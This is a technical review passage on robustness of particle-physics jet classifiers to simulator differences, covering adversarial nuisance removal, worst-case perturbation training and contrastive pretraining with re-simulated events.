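An adversary can remove only the differences that occur in its training data. If physicists train it on Pythia and Herwig, it learns what separates those two generators, but real jets may differ from both in other ways. Ghosh and Nachman tested this case in two physics problems. They trained a classifier against an adversary, then checked it on an extra sample, excluded from training, that represented real data.

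### From Pythia and Herwig to Sherpa

One task was to distinguish jets produced by W bosons from ordinary quark and gluon jets, called QCD jets after quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force. Pythia, Herwig or a third generator, Sherpa, simulated the parton shower and hadronisation. Herwig and Sherpa both form particles with a cluster model but implement it differently. The classifier was a small network with seven inputs: the jet's mass, its transverse momentum, and five measures of whether its energy lies in two clumps, as expected when a W boson decays into two quarks.

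Ghosh and Nachman trained a nominal classifier on Pythia alone, and an adversarial one on Pythia and Herwig together with $\lambda = 10$. The adversary predicted the generator from the classifier's score and the jet's true label. Including the label allowed it to penalise differences between generators within each class, so the goal was conditional invariance of the score. Unequal class balances between the generators therefore can't explain the results.

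The measure of performance was *background rejection*, the inverse of the share of QCD jets that pass the threshold. At a threshold that keeps 10% of W jets, the nominal classifier's rejection differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig. Adversarial training cut this difference to about 20% but lowered rejection overall. The difference between Pythia and Sherpa hardly changed.

Physicists often have only two hadronisation models, and they treat the difference between them as one standard deviation. Physicists with only Pythia and Herwig would have halved their stated uncertainty and had no sign that anything was wrong.

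As a control, Ghosh and Nachman trained a classifier on both generators with $\lambda = 0$. It performed about as well as the nominal classifier, so the change came from the adversary's penalty and not from the extra Herwig jets. They also found settings that reduced the Pythia–Herwig gap further, but those results varied a lot between training runs. A more effective adversary would have made the stated uncertainty even smaller, but its effect on the Sherpa results is unknown.

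### Leading order and next-to-leading order

Because the result might come from having just two generators, the other experiment used a continuous parameter, the *factorisation scale*. This is the energy at which a calculation separates short-distance from long-distance physics, and it has no true value in nature. Physicists calculate collisions as a series in powers of the strong coupling. A leading-order (LO) calculation keeps the first term, and a next-to-leading-order (NLO) calculation adds the next. Cutting the series short makes the answer depend on the scale. Physicists usually halve and double the scale and treat the resulting change as the uncertainty from the missing terms.

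Ghosh and Nachman trained the classifier to distinguish events with a single top quark from events with a W boson and jets, using 12 numbers that describe a muon and the jets. They simulated both kinds of event at leading order and reweighted them to reproduce 16 values of the scale, from half to twice its usual value. They trained the adversary to estimate the scale from the classifier's score and the label. As a reference, they also simulated the single-top events at next-to-leading order. The set-up is deliberately artificial, because a real analysis would use the most precise calculation available and have nothing better to compare it with.

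At 10% single-top efficiency, the nominal classifier's background rejection was about 75, and it was about 15% lower with the NLO events. Adversarial training reduced the classifier's sensitivity to the scale by a factor of two or more, but it also roughly halved the rejection. The difference between LO and NLO stayed the same or grew.

Tackmann (2024) points out in *Beyond Scale Variations* that if a higher-order result, such as NLO, lies outside the stated uncertainty of a lower-order one, that uncertainty was too small. The uncertainty may still be too small if the higher-order result lies inside it, because the two results could agree by luck. The difference between orders is therefore at best a rough lower limit on the uncertainty of the lower one. This strengthens the warning from the single-top experiment, because the true LO uncertainty could be larger than the gap to NLO.

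### Why the estimate shrinks and the error stays

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that jets can differ from Pythia's in two ways, $a$ and $b$, and that these differences shift a tagger's efficiency by

$$c_1 a + c_2 b$$

percentage points. Herwig differs from Pythia only in $a$, while nature differs mainly in $b$.

| Source of jets | a | b | Shift before removal (c1 = 1, c2 = 1) | Shift after removal (c1 = 0, c2 = 1) |
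|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Herwig | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Nature | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The adversary can tell Pythia from Herwig only through $a$, so training drives $c_1$ to zero. The adversarial penalty doesn't affect $c_2$, because $b$ is the same in both simulators. The estimated uncertainty, which is the shift between Pythia and Herwig, falls from 4 points to 0, but the actual error falls only from 4 to 3.

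So the tagger is slightly better on real jets in this example, but its error estimate is less reliable. Ghosh and Nachman argue that making a classifier independent of a theory parameter removes the only way to determine its theory uncertainty, without reducing that uncertainty to zero. The actual error can also grow. If the classifier makes up for the loss of $a$ by relying more on $b$, and $c_2$ rises to 1.5, the error becomes 4.5 points. Something like this might explain why the difference between LO and NLO didn't shrink, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

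The example favors the ordinary estimate. If nature were at $b = 10$, an uncertainty of 4 would have been far too small even before the adversarial training. Comparing two generators is useful only if they differ from each other about as much as they differ from nature, which nobody can guarantee. There is some reason to hope for this before the training, since both differences come from the same gaps in physicists' knowledge, but much less afterwards, because the training selectively shrinks the difference between the generators.

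The 3-point error matters less when physicists can measure a scale factor, because they will notice and correct it. They can't measure one in a search for a hypothetical particle, where comparing simulators may be their only check.

### When removal is sound

Ghosh and Nachman still consider removal sound when physicists have broken the uncertainty down completely into its most fundamental components, each with a clear statistical meaning. In the illustration, a complete list would include $b$. A component has statistical meaning if it has a true value and we can use a measurement to determine how probable different values are. A detector's energy scale qualifies, but the factorisation scale doesn't, because its factor-of-two range is a convention rather than a measured range. *Statistical Patterns of Theory Uncertainties* (2022) warns more generally that treating every nuisance parameter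 as a random draw from a known distribution can make the final errors misleadingly small.

Even when the condition holds, removal helps only if the classifier doesn't need the nuisance to perform well. Otherwise it may be better to keep the dependence and fit the parameter to the data.

Adding Sherpa to the training might not be enough. In the illustration, a third simulator with $b = 2$ would drive $c_2$ to zero, but nature could differ in a further direction $d$, and no sample would be left to detect it. Each removal may also reduce performance. Ghosh and Nachman advise physicists to leave theory uncertainties in the classifier until they know the full set of components.

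For one kind of uncertainty, physicists have since come closer to a proper list. Tackmann replaces the variation of scales with *theory nuisance parameters*. If a calculation supplies $f_0$ and $f_1$ in the series

$$f(\alpha) = f_0 + f_1\alpha + f_2\alpha^2 + \dots,$$

the main thing missing is $f_2$. It has a true value, which a harder calculation could provide, so one can treat it as an unknown parameter, estimate its plausible range from series that are already known, and let data narrow it down. Two predictions that depend on the same missing ingredient share the same parameter, so their errors move together as they should. The CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider used a theory model of this kind in its recent precision measurement of the W boson's mass.

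This largely meets the condition for missing higher orders, but not for hadronisation. The string and cluster models are not successive terms of one series, and nobody knows the coefficient that would turn one into the other. *Climbing to the Top of the ATLAS 13 TeV data* (2024) describes a more modest change to a different uncertainty, how the initial collision joins on to the parton shower. ATLAS physicists had covered this by comparing two generator set-ups, and they replaced the comparison with variations inside a single set-up. These variations are easier to interpret, but by definition they can't capture a structural difference between models.

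### When the best feature is also the main difference

Butter, Dillon and colleagues (2022), in *Performance versus Resilience in Modern Quark-Gluon Tagging*, examined the warning in a harder task, telling quark jets from gluon jets. They trained a version of ParticleNet on each of the three generators and tested each version on all three. The table gives the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the tagger ranks a random quark jet above a random gluon jet. Guessing gives 0.5.

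| Tested on | Trained on Pythia | Trained on Sherpa | Trained on Herwig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.886 |
| Sherpa | 0.856 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Herwig | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.833 |

The tagger trained on Pythia drops by 0.096 when it is applied to Herwig, but even a tagger trained on Herwig reaches only 0.833 there. So 0.067 of the drop arises because Herwig's quark and gluon jets are more alike, and only 0.029 because the tagger learned from the wrong generator. *A compact, interrogable Tree Tensor Network Jet Tagger on Lund declustering trees* (2026) attaches the same caveat to its own comparison of Pythia and Herwig scores. Adversarial training doesn't distinguish between these two causes, because it pushes the tagger towards equal score distributions on both generators. If Herwig's jets really are harder to separate, the tagger can achieve this only by separating Pythia's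 jets less well.

The cause is the number of particles in the jet. Gluons radiate more than quarks, so this number is the best single feature for the task. All three generators produce roughly the same distribution for quark jets, but for gluon jets the distribution peaks at 45 to 50 particles in Pythia and about 40 in Herwig. Removing the difference between the generators would remove the best feature, so Butter and colleagues infer from these distributions that adversarial training here is "bound to fail". In Ghosh and Nachman's W-jet experiment, however, the classifier remained usable, presumably because mass and the two-clump structure still carried much of the information.

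Butter and colleagues instead propose interpolating between the generators. They train another network to estimate how many times more probable each jet is under Pythia than under Herwig, and weight the Herwig jets by that ratio raised to a power $r$. The weighted sample ranges from Herwig at $r=0$ to an approximation of Pythia at $r=1$. They then choose $r$ by testing on Sherpa, which stands in for real calibration data. The AUC was best near $r=1$, but the scores were most accurate as probabilities near $r=0$.

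Varying $r$ between 0.5 and 1 changed the performance on Sherpa less than retraining the network did, but the remaining gap to a tagger trained on Sherpa was significant compared with both changes. Interpolating between Pythia and Herwig therefore also underestimated the uncertainty for Sherpa, even without an adversary.

### Training against worst-case perturbations

Another approach requires no list of simulators at all. Rothen, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing generalization in high-energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks*, trained on one generator and made the classifier robust to small changes chosen to do the most harm. There is no second network here that guesses a nuisance; "adversarial" refers to the harmful changes. For changes to the input, training seeks the weights $w$ that achieve

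$$\min_w \; \operatorname{mean} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(w, x+\delta, y),$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. Finding the worst $\delta$ exactly would take too long, so the experiment compared approximations:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, which moves every input in the direction that raises the loss.
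- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several such steps, five in this case, and pulls the input back within the limit whenever it strays outside.
- Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) perturbs the weights instead of the inputs. It computes the gradient at the harmful weights and applies it to the original ones. A sparse version, SSAM-D, perturbs only a changing subset of weights.

The idea is that a classifier whose loss rises steeply after a small change will probably also suffer when simulation gives way to reality.

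The task was to distinguish Higgs bosons that decay into two bottom quarks from ordinary jets. Rothen and colleagues trained on Pythia and tested on Herwig, then did the reverse. They chose settings such as $\epsilon$ using only the training generator, so the test generator was fully held out. They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between a classifier trained ordinarily on the training generator (0%) and one trained ordinarily on the test generator (100%). This scale accounts for one generator's jets being harder to separate than the other's.

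| Method | Pythia to Herwig: AUC gap closed | Pythia to Herwig: rejection gap closed | Herwig to Pythia: AUC gap closed | Herwig to Pythia: rejection gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 44% | 25% | 20% | 7% |
| SSAM-D | 47% | 29% | 23% | 14% |
| FGSM | 21% | 3% | 44% | 27% |
| PGD | 46% | 25% | 76% | 62% |

Every method helped in both directions, but not equally. At 85% signal efficiency, PGD raised the background rejection from 15.0 to 20.7 from Herwig to Pythia, where the target was 24.2. From Pythia to Herwig, the increase was only from 11.3 to 13.8, with a target of 21.2. Perturbing the inputs worked better than perturbing the weights from Herwig to Pythia, but worse from Pythia to Herwig.

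Rothen and colleagues attribute part of this asymmetry to jet mass. Training with perturbed inputs made the classifier rely more on mass, which separates Higgs jets from ordinary ones better in Pythia than in Herwig. Some of the improvement on Pythia therefore came from this heavier reliance on mass. On real jets, the benefit would depend on which generator describes the masses better.

The results don't fully fit the theory about steepness either. For Higgs jets in Pythia, PGD more than doubled the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, while SAM reduced it, yet both improved transfer to Herwig by about the same amount. PGD also did better than ordinary training when tested on the generator used for training. Rothen and colleagues suspect that the ordinary classifier was overfitting. If so, some of the gain would have little to do with simulators.

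This approach has one advantage over removing the Pythia–Herwig difference. It trains on Pythia without using Herwig, so the remaining gap between the two can still serve as a rough error estimate, unless someone tunes $\epsilon$ until the gap looks small. The experiment included no third generator or collision data, and Rothen and colleagues name tests on real data as the most important next step.

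### Current practice at ATLAS and CMS

CMS already trains its taggers for bottom and charm quarks on perturbed inputs. *HHH Whitepaper* (2024) compares real data with simulation for one of them, DeepJet, using events with two muons, probably from a Z boson. With ordinary training, the ratio of data to simulation oscillated across the range of scores. Training on perturbed inputs brought data and simulation closer together, with similar tagging performance. This is better evidence than agreement between two generators, though it covers only one selection of events. *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS* (Sarkar, 2026) reports that CMS also trains its newer tagger, UPart, on distorted inputs. For tau leptons, CMS went further, using domain adaptation to align simulated distributions with real ones. That removes the specific weakness of the Pythia–Herwig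 experiment but brings back the problem of missing labels.

ATLAS relies more on checking and correcting. Its current tagger for bottom and charm quarks, GN2, trains on collisions showered with Pythia. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025) tests it on Herwig and Sherpa samples, where the share of jets that passed changed by up to 2% for bottom jets, 4% for light jets and 10% for charm jets. In most comparisons, GN2 depends on the generator no more than its simpler predecessor, which is the collaboration's overall conclusion. But at the 70% setting, Herwig lowered the charm-jet pass rate by 9.6% for GN2 and by 4.9% for the older tagger. ATLAS then measures the efficiencies in collision data and corrects the simulation. The correction still depends partly on the generators, because the largest uncertainty in the bottom-jet measurement comes from modelling the top-quark events that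 supply the jets.

When physicists estimate a tagger's uncertainty from simulation, they still rely on comparing simulations, which adversarial removal would undermine. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) takes the full difference between Pythia and Herwig as the modelling uncertainty for signal jets. For background jets, it compares two shower models within Herwig and two hadronisation models within Sherpa to separate the two causes. Training the tagger to give equal scores on Pythia and Herwig would shrink the signal uncertainty by construction.

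One can also choose a tagger that is less sensitive to the simulator. *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging* (Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou, 2025) compared many architectures and found that the more complex ones generally had higher AUCs but changed more between Pythia and Herwig. Training small networks to imitate a large one improved many of them, but none beat the best existing trade-offs.

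Gambhir and colleagues then used two taggers trained on Pythia to estimate the share of quark jets in Herwig samples, which stood in for real data. When the true share was 50%, the large network estimated 29.6% and the small one 33.6%. A correction that reweighted jets from one generator to resemble the other's changed these estimates to 52.9 ± 0.6% and 47.8 ± 1.7%. They count the large network as biased and the small one as unbiased, but the two errors are similar in size, so this verdict depends largely on the small network's wider error bar. The case for the small network is stronger at a true share of 25%, where it was wrong by 1.8 points and the large one by 5.5.

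## Contrastive pretraining on augmented and re-simulated data

Contrastive pretraining uses pairs of inputs that come from the same underlying example but differ in something irrelevant. Unlike adversarial removal, it needs no record of the nuisance. A network first learns a representation from these pairs, usually without labels, and then learns the task from labelled examples in a shorter step called *fine-tuning*.

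### The contrastive loss

Physicists have mostly adopted SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith, Norouzi and Hinton introduced for images in 2020. Each training step takes $N$ examples and makes two versions of each, for instance by cropping and recolouring a photograph in two ways. The two versions of one example form a *positive pair*, and any two inputs from different examples form a *negative pair*. The network turns each of the $2N$ inputs into a vector $z$. The similarity of two vectors, $\text{sim}(u,v) = u \cdot v / (|u||v|)$, is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and $-1$ if they are opposite.

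For an input $i$ with partner $j$, Rieck, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Learning Strategies for Jet Physics*, write the loss as

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

and average it over all $2N$ inputs. The fraction works like the probability of picking the true partner from the $2N-1$ other inputs, so this is the loss of an ordinary classifier whose task is to find each input's partner. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the closest candidates count. A small $\tau$ magnifies differences in similarity, and then a single close stranger can dominate the sum.

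If the network maps two versions of jet A to $A=(1,0)$ and $A'=(0.8,0.6)$, and two versions of jet B to $B=(0,1)$ and $B'=(-0.6,0.8)$, all four vectors have length 1, so the similarity between any two is their dot product. $A'$ has similarity 0.8 to its partner $A$, 0.6 to $B$ and 0 to $B'$. At $\tau=0.5$ the three exponentials are 4.95, 3.32 and 1, so the partner's share is $4.95/9.27 = 0.53$ and the loss for $A'$ is 0.63. For $A$ the similarities are 0.8, 0 and $-0.6$, and the loss is 0.23. By symmetry $B$ has the same loss as $A'$, and $B'$ the same as $A$, so the average is 0.43. At $\tau=0.1$ the loss for $A$ drops to 0.0003 and that for $A'$ to 0.13. Nearly all the remaining loss then comes from $A'$ and $B$ being too close together.

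Training lowers the loss by moving the vectors of paired inputs closer together, which raises the numerator, and moving those of unpaired inputs farther apart, which lowers the rest of the denominator. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020) calls these effects alignment and uniformity. If the loss measured only alignment, a network could minimize it by giving every input the same vector.

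The same four inputs also show which features survive. Suppose the representation can encode only one yes-or-no feature, as $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, with $\tau=0.5$.

| What the representation encodes | Average loss |
|---|---|
| A feature that both versions of a jet share, and that differs between A and B | 0.04 |
| Nothing (all four vectors are equal) | 1.10 |
| A feature that takes a new random value in every version | 2.05 |

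Encoding nothing gives a loss of $\log 3$, because all three candidates look equally likely. Encoding the random feature gives a higher loss, because it often makes an unrelated example look like the matching one. Training therefore removes the random feature without anyone having to identify it. But the first row would be the same if the shared feature were a simulator artefact.

### Content, style and the factor that nobody varies

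Real inputs mix many features at once. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that the same sorting still happens under certain conditions. The paper assumes that a function $f$ produces each input, $x = f(c,s)$, from two groups of hidden quantities, the *content* $c$ and the *style* $s$. The second version, $\tilde{x} = f(c,\tilde{s})$, has the same content, but a random subset of the components of $s$ has changed. The theorem closest to practice assumes the following.

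- $f$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so an input fully determines its content and style.
- The hidden quantities are continuous, with a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere.
- Every component of the style has some chance of changing between the two versions, and when it does, it can move to any value in some neighbourhood of its old one.
- The representation has exactly as many dimensions, $n_c$, as the content.

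Now let $g$ be any smooth encoder with outputs between 0 and 1 in each dimension that minimises

$$\operatorname{mean} \|g(x)-g(\tilde{x})\|^2 - H(g(x)),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is largest when the outputs spread evenly over the available space. Then $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. In words, the representation contains all of the content and depends on nothing else. As the number of negative pairs grows, the contrastive loss approaches an objective of this kind, with alignment as the first term and uniformity as the second.

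The proof starts from the lowest possible value of the loss, 0, which requires perfect alignment and a perfectly even spread. An encoder that uses only the content and stretches it evenly over the space achieves this, so every other minimiser must too. If a minimiser depended on style anywhere, a change of style would separate the two versions for a positive share of pairs, and alignment would fail. Every minimiser must therefore depend on content alone. Von Kügelgen and colleagues then use an earlier result to show that such a function can't spread its outputs evenly if it maps different contents to the same point.

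Content and style may be correlated, so an encoder that ignores style completely can still reveal it through the content. In a test on synthetic data with five content and five style variables, a regression on the learned representation recovered the content almost perfectly in every setting ($R^2$ of 0.98 or more, where 1 is perfect). It recovered almost none of the style when all the variables were independent (0.07), but most of it when the style depended on the content (0.80). The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee marginal invariance, and a newly trained attacker like Elazar and Goldberg's could succeed even at the optimum.

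By these definitions, content is whatever the augmentations never change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point this out and warn users in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging to keep it in mind. If pileup differs from event to event but is always the same in both versions of an event, it counts as content, and an encoder that reaches the optimum must keep it. If the representation has too few dimensions for all the content, it holds a mixture, and may lose some of the useful content while keeping the pileup.

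If every training sample uses the same wrong constant in the detector model, the error doesn't vary, so the encoder learns neither to keep it nor to ignore it. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how the encoder responds to real data, where the constant has a different value. The theorem also assumes that a single function $f$ produces both versions. One could treat the choice between Pythia and Herwig as another style variable, but that choice is discrete, and nature would be a third value that never occurred in training.

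### When the nuisance varies only between pairs

Whether contrastive training removes a randomised nuisance depends on where the randomisation happens. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar, 2021) examines a method that learns from simulated videos of objects being pushed. The network uses the current image and the robot's action to predict the representation of the next image. The true next image is the positive example, and images from other moments or other videos are the negatives. The simulator gives the scenes random textures to encourage the network to ignore them.

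But the current and the next image show the same texture, while most of the negatives show another. The network can therefore pick out the right image by texture alone, as in the first row of the table above, and the loss doesn't penalize this. To prevent it, Rabinovitz and colleagues render the next image again with a new random texture, so that the physical state is the only thing the two images reliably share. They also considered using one texture for a whole batch, which would make texture useless for telling the images apart. But that would require many simulated scenes for every texture, and the examples in each batch would be too alike for efficient training.

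They also prove that, for this corrected loss, some optimal network ignores the texture. The proof relies on an assumption they call idealistic, that the network processes physical state and texture in separate terms and adds them together. It also doesn't rule out other optima that still use the texture. But for a simulated rope in the same position with two different textures, the corrected loss reduced the mean squared distance between the representations from 1.06 to 0.11.

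Rabinovitz and colleagues then had a real robot arm push a cube to make the scene match a goal image. At each step, the planner compared 1,000 possible pushes and chose the one whose predicted representation was closest to that of the goal. With goal images from the real camera, the cube ended on average 7.6 cm from its target, compared with 15.3 cm for the uncorrected method. With simulated goal images, the distances were 3.5 and 10.0 cm. These averages come from only 16 and 21 trials, with standard deviations of 3 to 9 cm. Both networks started from one pretrained on photographs, but neither trained on images of the real robot. Some test scenes also contained objects that were never in the simulation. Randomising appearance within the pairs evidently helped the network handle some changes in appearance that nobody had simulated.

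### Lost information and shortcut features

The loss removes whatever varies within a pair, including information that a later task might need. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, give the example of a network that has learned to ignore colour and then has to tell red cars from yellow ones. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained a network on rendered images of seven kinds of object, using small random crops and colour distortion. A linear classifier then identified the object perfectly, but the colour of the background was almost impossible to recover ($R^2$ of 0.02), so the representation would fail on a task that depended on that colour.

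Xiao and colleagues propose learning several representations on top of a shared network, each invariant to all augmentations except one. A later task that depends on colour can then use the representation that kept it. Combining all the representations worked best on every task they tried. The user doesn't have to decide in advance which augmentations are harmless, but somebody still has to supply an augmentation for each factor.

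Correct pairs can also produce a poor representation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained a model with small crops as the only augmentation. The kind of object never changed between versions of an image, so it should have counted as content. But a linear classifier trained on the representation identified the kind only 14% of the time, which is chance level for seven kinds. The representation had instead kept the background colour, which every crop of an image shares and is much easier to compute.

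Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, call this *feature suppression* and show that reducing the loss further doesn't necessarily fix it. They consider inputs with several independent features, each distributed uniformly over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output. For any one of these features, one encoder that minimises the loss distinguishes its values and another discards it completely. This doesn't contradict the content–style theorem, which requires the output to have as many dimensions as the content. Here a single feature already fills the output space, and the loss doesn't determine which feature that is.

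In practice, contrastive encoders tend to favour easy features. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on images that combine one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures, and another seven on photographs with a handwritten digit pasted over them. Encoders with a lower contrastive loss were better at colour and digits but worse at shape, texture and the objects in the photographs. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ improved performance on shape and texture but worsened it on colour. They also prove that if all the inputs in a batch share a feature, every optimal encoder discards it, because it can't help identify an input's partner. This explains the trade-off, since a low temperature comes close to this condition by concentrating training on inputs that aren't partners but that the current features can barely tell apart.

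Their fix, *implicit feature modification*, makes the current features less useful during training. It shifts each partner's vector away from the input's own vector and each stranger's vector towards it, because these directions raise the loss most for a shift of a given small size $\epsilon$. For unit vectors, this subtracts $\epsilon$ from the positive similarity and adds it to the negative ones. In the batch of four, with $\tau=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the loss for $A'$ rises from 0.63 to 0.83, and the network has to find further differences between the jets to lower it again. Training minimises the average of the ordinary and modified losses. Robinson and colleagues report less suppression and better results on ordinary and medical images.

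This repair could help or hurt when the nuisance is unlisted. If a simulator artefact is the easy feature that the network learns instead of the physics, modification should recover some of the physics. But it also encourages the network to use more of what the two versions share, including the artefact.

### Re-simulating the rest of the event

Cropping and recolouring are crude ways to produce a pair. A simulator can do better, because it generates each event in stages and can repeat the later ones. *Re-Simulation-based Self-Supervised Learning for Pre-Training Physics Foundation Models* (Harris, Kagan and colleagues, 2024) uses this repeated simulation to learn representations of jets, in a method called RS3L.

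1. Simulate a collision up to the outgoing Higgs boson, quark or gluon, and store that state. For Higgs bosons and gluons, it includes the first decay or splitting.
2. Run the remaining stages (shower, hadronisation and detector) with standard Pythia settings. The result is the nominal jet.
3. Go back to the stored state and run the remaining stages four more times: with a new random seed in Pythia, with the scale that governs Pythia's final-state radiation multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$, with that scale divided by $\sqrt{2}$, and with Herwig in place of Pythia.
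4. Pair the nominal jet with one of its four alternatives, chosen at random, and train with the contrastive loss.

Harris and colleagues trained on 5 million events, half with Higgs jets and half with QCD jets, in batches of 100 pairs. The representation has eight dimensions; versions with 128 and 512 did about equally well. They set $\tau$ to 0.1 because that value separated Higgs from QCD jets best. The contrastive training used no labels, but the two kinds of jet still moved to opposite ends of the representation space.

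The point of intervention determines what counts as a nuisance, because the representation is trained to keep information from before that point and ignore variation introduced after it. A new seed redraws thousands of random choices in the shower that nobody has to list or record, but it changes only what the program draws at random. The fixed constants of the string model stay the same in every run with Pythia, as do the settings of the detector simulation in all five versions. Harris and colleagues describe the set of augmentations as limited only by the knowledge in the simulator, but they changed just one setting and swapped one program.

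To classify jets, they either kept the pretrained network fixed and trained a single layer on top, or continued to train all its weights. The table gives the rejection of QCD jets at a threshold that keeps half of the Higgs jets.

| Training | Labelled jets | QCD rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on 5 million jets, then fixed | 3 million | 64 |
| Pretrained on 5 million jets, all weights retrained | 3 million | 380 |
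| Labels only | 3 million | 317 |
| Labels only | 8 million | 381 |

The pretrained network outperformed one trained on the same labelled jets, but only matched one trained on as many jets in total. Since a simulation provides labels automatically, the second comparison seems fairer. Pretraining does, however, produce a network that can be reused for other tasks. Harris and colleagues fine-tuned the same network to identify W jets, which were not used in pretraining. At a threshold that keeps 30% of W jets, it reached a rejection of 1,928 with 3 million labelled jets, compared with 1,763 without pretraining. With 1 million, the figures were 1,589 and 1,288.

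They measured robustness by the Wasserstein distance between a tagger's scores on nominal and on altered jets, which is roughly the average distance the scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. Between Pythia and Herwig, the fixed network had a distance of 0.0011. This was by far the smallest, but a tagger that gave every jet the same score would reach zero, and this one had lost most of its rejection. With all weights retrained, the distance was 0.0140. A network trained only on labels had a distance of 0.0218 with 3 million jets and 0.0132 with 8 million, so pretraining again made little difference when the total number of jets was equal.

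Herwig was among the simulators used for training in these runs. Harris and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure without it, which is the closest they came to testing on an unseen simulator.

| Variations in training | Pythia–Herwig distance, pretrained (5 + 3 million jets) | Pythia–Herwig distance, labels only (8 million jets) |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | 0.0335 | 0.0447 |
| New seeds and altered radiation | 0.0358 | 0.0387 |
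| New seeds, altered radiation and Herwig | 0.0140 | 0.0132 |

Pretraining with new seeds alone cut the distance to the unseen Herwig by a quarter. Perhaps a network that ignores how Pythia's showers differ from run to run depends less on the details of the shower. Harris and colleagues consider the effect worth further study, but it is modest, since including Herwig in the pretraining more than halved the remaining distance. Varying the radiation scale as well as the seeds didn't bring the pretrained network any closer to Herwig, as one might expect if the difference between the programs is structural. The experiment used no third generator and no real data, so RS3L has not had a test equivalent to Ghosh and Nachman's with Sherpa.

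### Where to cut the simulation

The stage at which re-simulation begins determines what a pair shares, which the network treats as content, and what differs, which it treats as style. If re-simulation begins before the parton shower, the new shower changes the number of particles in the jet. That number is the best single feature for telling quarks from gluons, so pairs that share only the initial particle should discourage the network from relying on it too closely. Rieck and colleagues therefore re-simulated only the steps after the parton shower, so their pairs share the shower and differ in hadronisation and in the response of a detailed simulated detector.

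Rieck and colleagues also tried the earlier cut and found similar performance at identifying gluon jets. The feared loss of information didn't show up in this task, but they still expect the later cut to preserve more information for other tasks.

Cutting the simulation even later, so that the two versions shared all their particles and differed only in the detector response, caused a clear failure. The representation could end up ignoring the calorimeter, the part of the detector that measures energy. Charged-particle tracks are precise and come out nearly the same in both versions, while calorimeter signals fluctuate widely, so the network could match the two versions from the tracks alone. This is another case of feature suppression, and it left half of the network's input unused. Re-running the hadronisation fixed the problem because the tracks then differed as well.

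Re-simulating part of the chain worked even less well for Wilkinson, Radev and Alonso-Monsalve (2025) in *Contrastive Learning for Robust Representations of Neutrino Data*. They used simulated images of single particles in a liquid-argon detector, a type used to study neutrinos, and re-simulated only the detector response, changing the electric field and how electrons spread and disappear in the argon. When these settings varied within realistic ranges, the two versions of each image were so alike that the network learned no useful features. Adding the re-simulated pairs to other augmentations brought only marginal gains, even on test data with the same altered settings. Wilkinson and colleagues advise against re-simulation for this purpose, given how much computing it takes.

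Generic augmentations worked much better. Wilkinson and colleagues rotated and shifted the images, dropped some of the points and added random noise to the energies. They then tested on data with random shifts in nine settings of the detector's electronics, such as gain, noise and thresholds, none of which had varied in training. An ordinary classifier with the same augmentations identified the particle 87.3% of the time at the original settings, but only 54% of the time on one of the shifted sets. A contrastive network that also used labels scored 87.0% at the original settings and between 84.5% and 87.3% on the shifted sets. One without labels stayed between 83.0% and 84.1%. A domain-adversarial network reached 74% at best, which they attribute to the difficulty of adversarial training and a lack of varied examples for each shifted set.

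The classifier had the same augmentations, so the contrastive loss must have contributed much of the robustness. The version with labels also treats different particles of the same type as positive pairs, so anything that varies within a type counts as style, even if nobody thought to augment it.

The result is encouraging for unlisted nuisances, but the augmentations had already covered the effects of the ones tested. Shifting the nine electronic settings, which nobody had listed, mostly rescales the signals, removes some points and moves others, and the augmentations did much the same. A fault that changed the images in some other way might have reduced accuracy more. In a second simulated detector, built from plastic cubes, the nuisance was light that leaks from one cube into the next. Both contrastive networks again lost less accuracy than the classifier as the leakage moved away from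 its training value, and the one trained without labels lost almost none. Both tests used only simulated data.

### Contrastive pretraining and its alternatives

Rieck and colleagues compared contrastive pretraining with an *autoencoder*, which learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. On jets, the purely self-trained autoencoder did much worse than the contrastive network at identifying gluons and tau leptons. With the contrastive representation, a simple vote among the most similar jets correctly identified 97% of tau jets and 71% of gluon jets. This fits the distinction between content and style, because an autoencoder has to reproduce the random details of the shower and detector that a contrastive network learns to drop.

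Training with labels from the start was slightly better still. Contrastive pretraining did better only for tau leptons, and only when labelled jets were scarce. Rieck and colleagues used 350,000 pairs for pretraining, far fewer than the 5 million events of RS3L, so larger samples might change which method does better.

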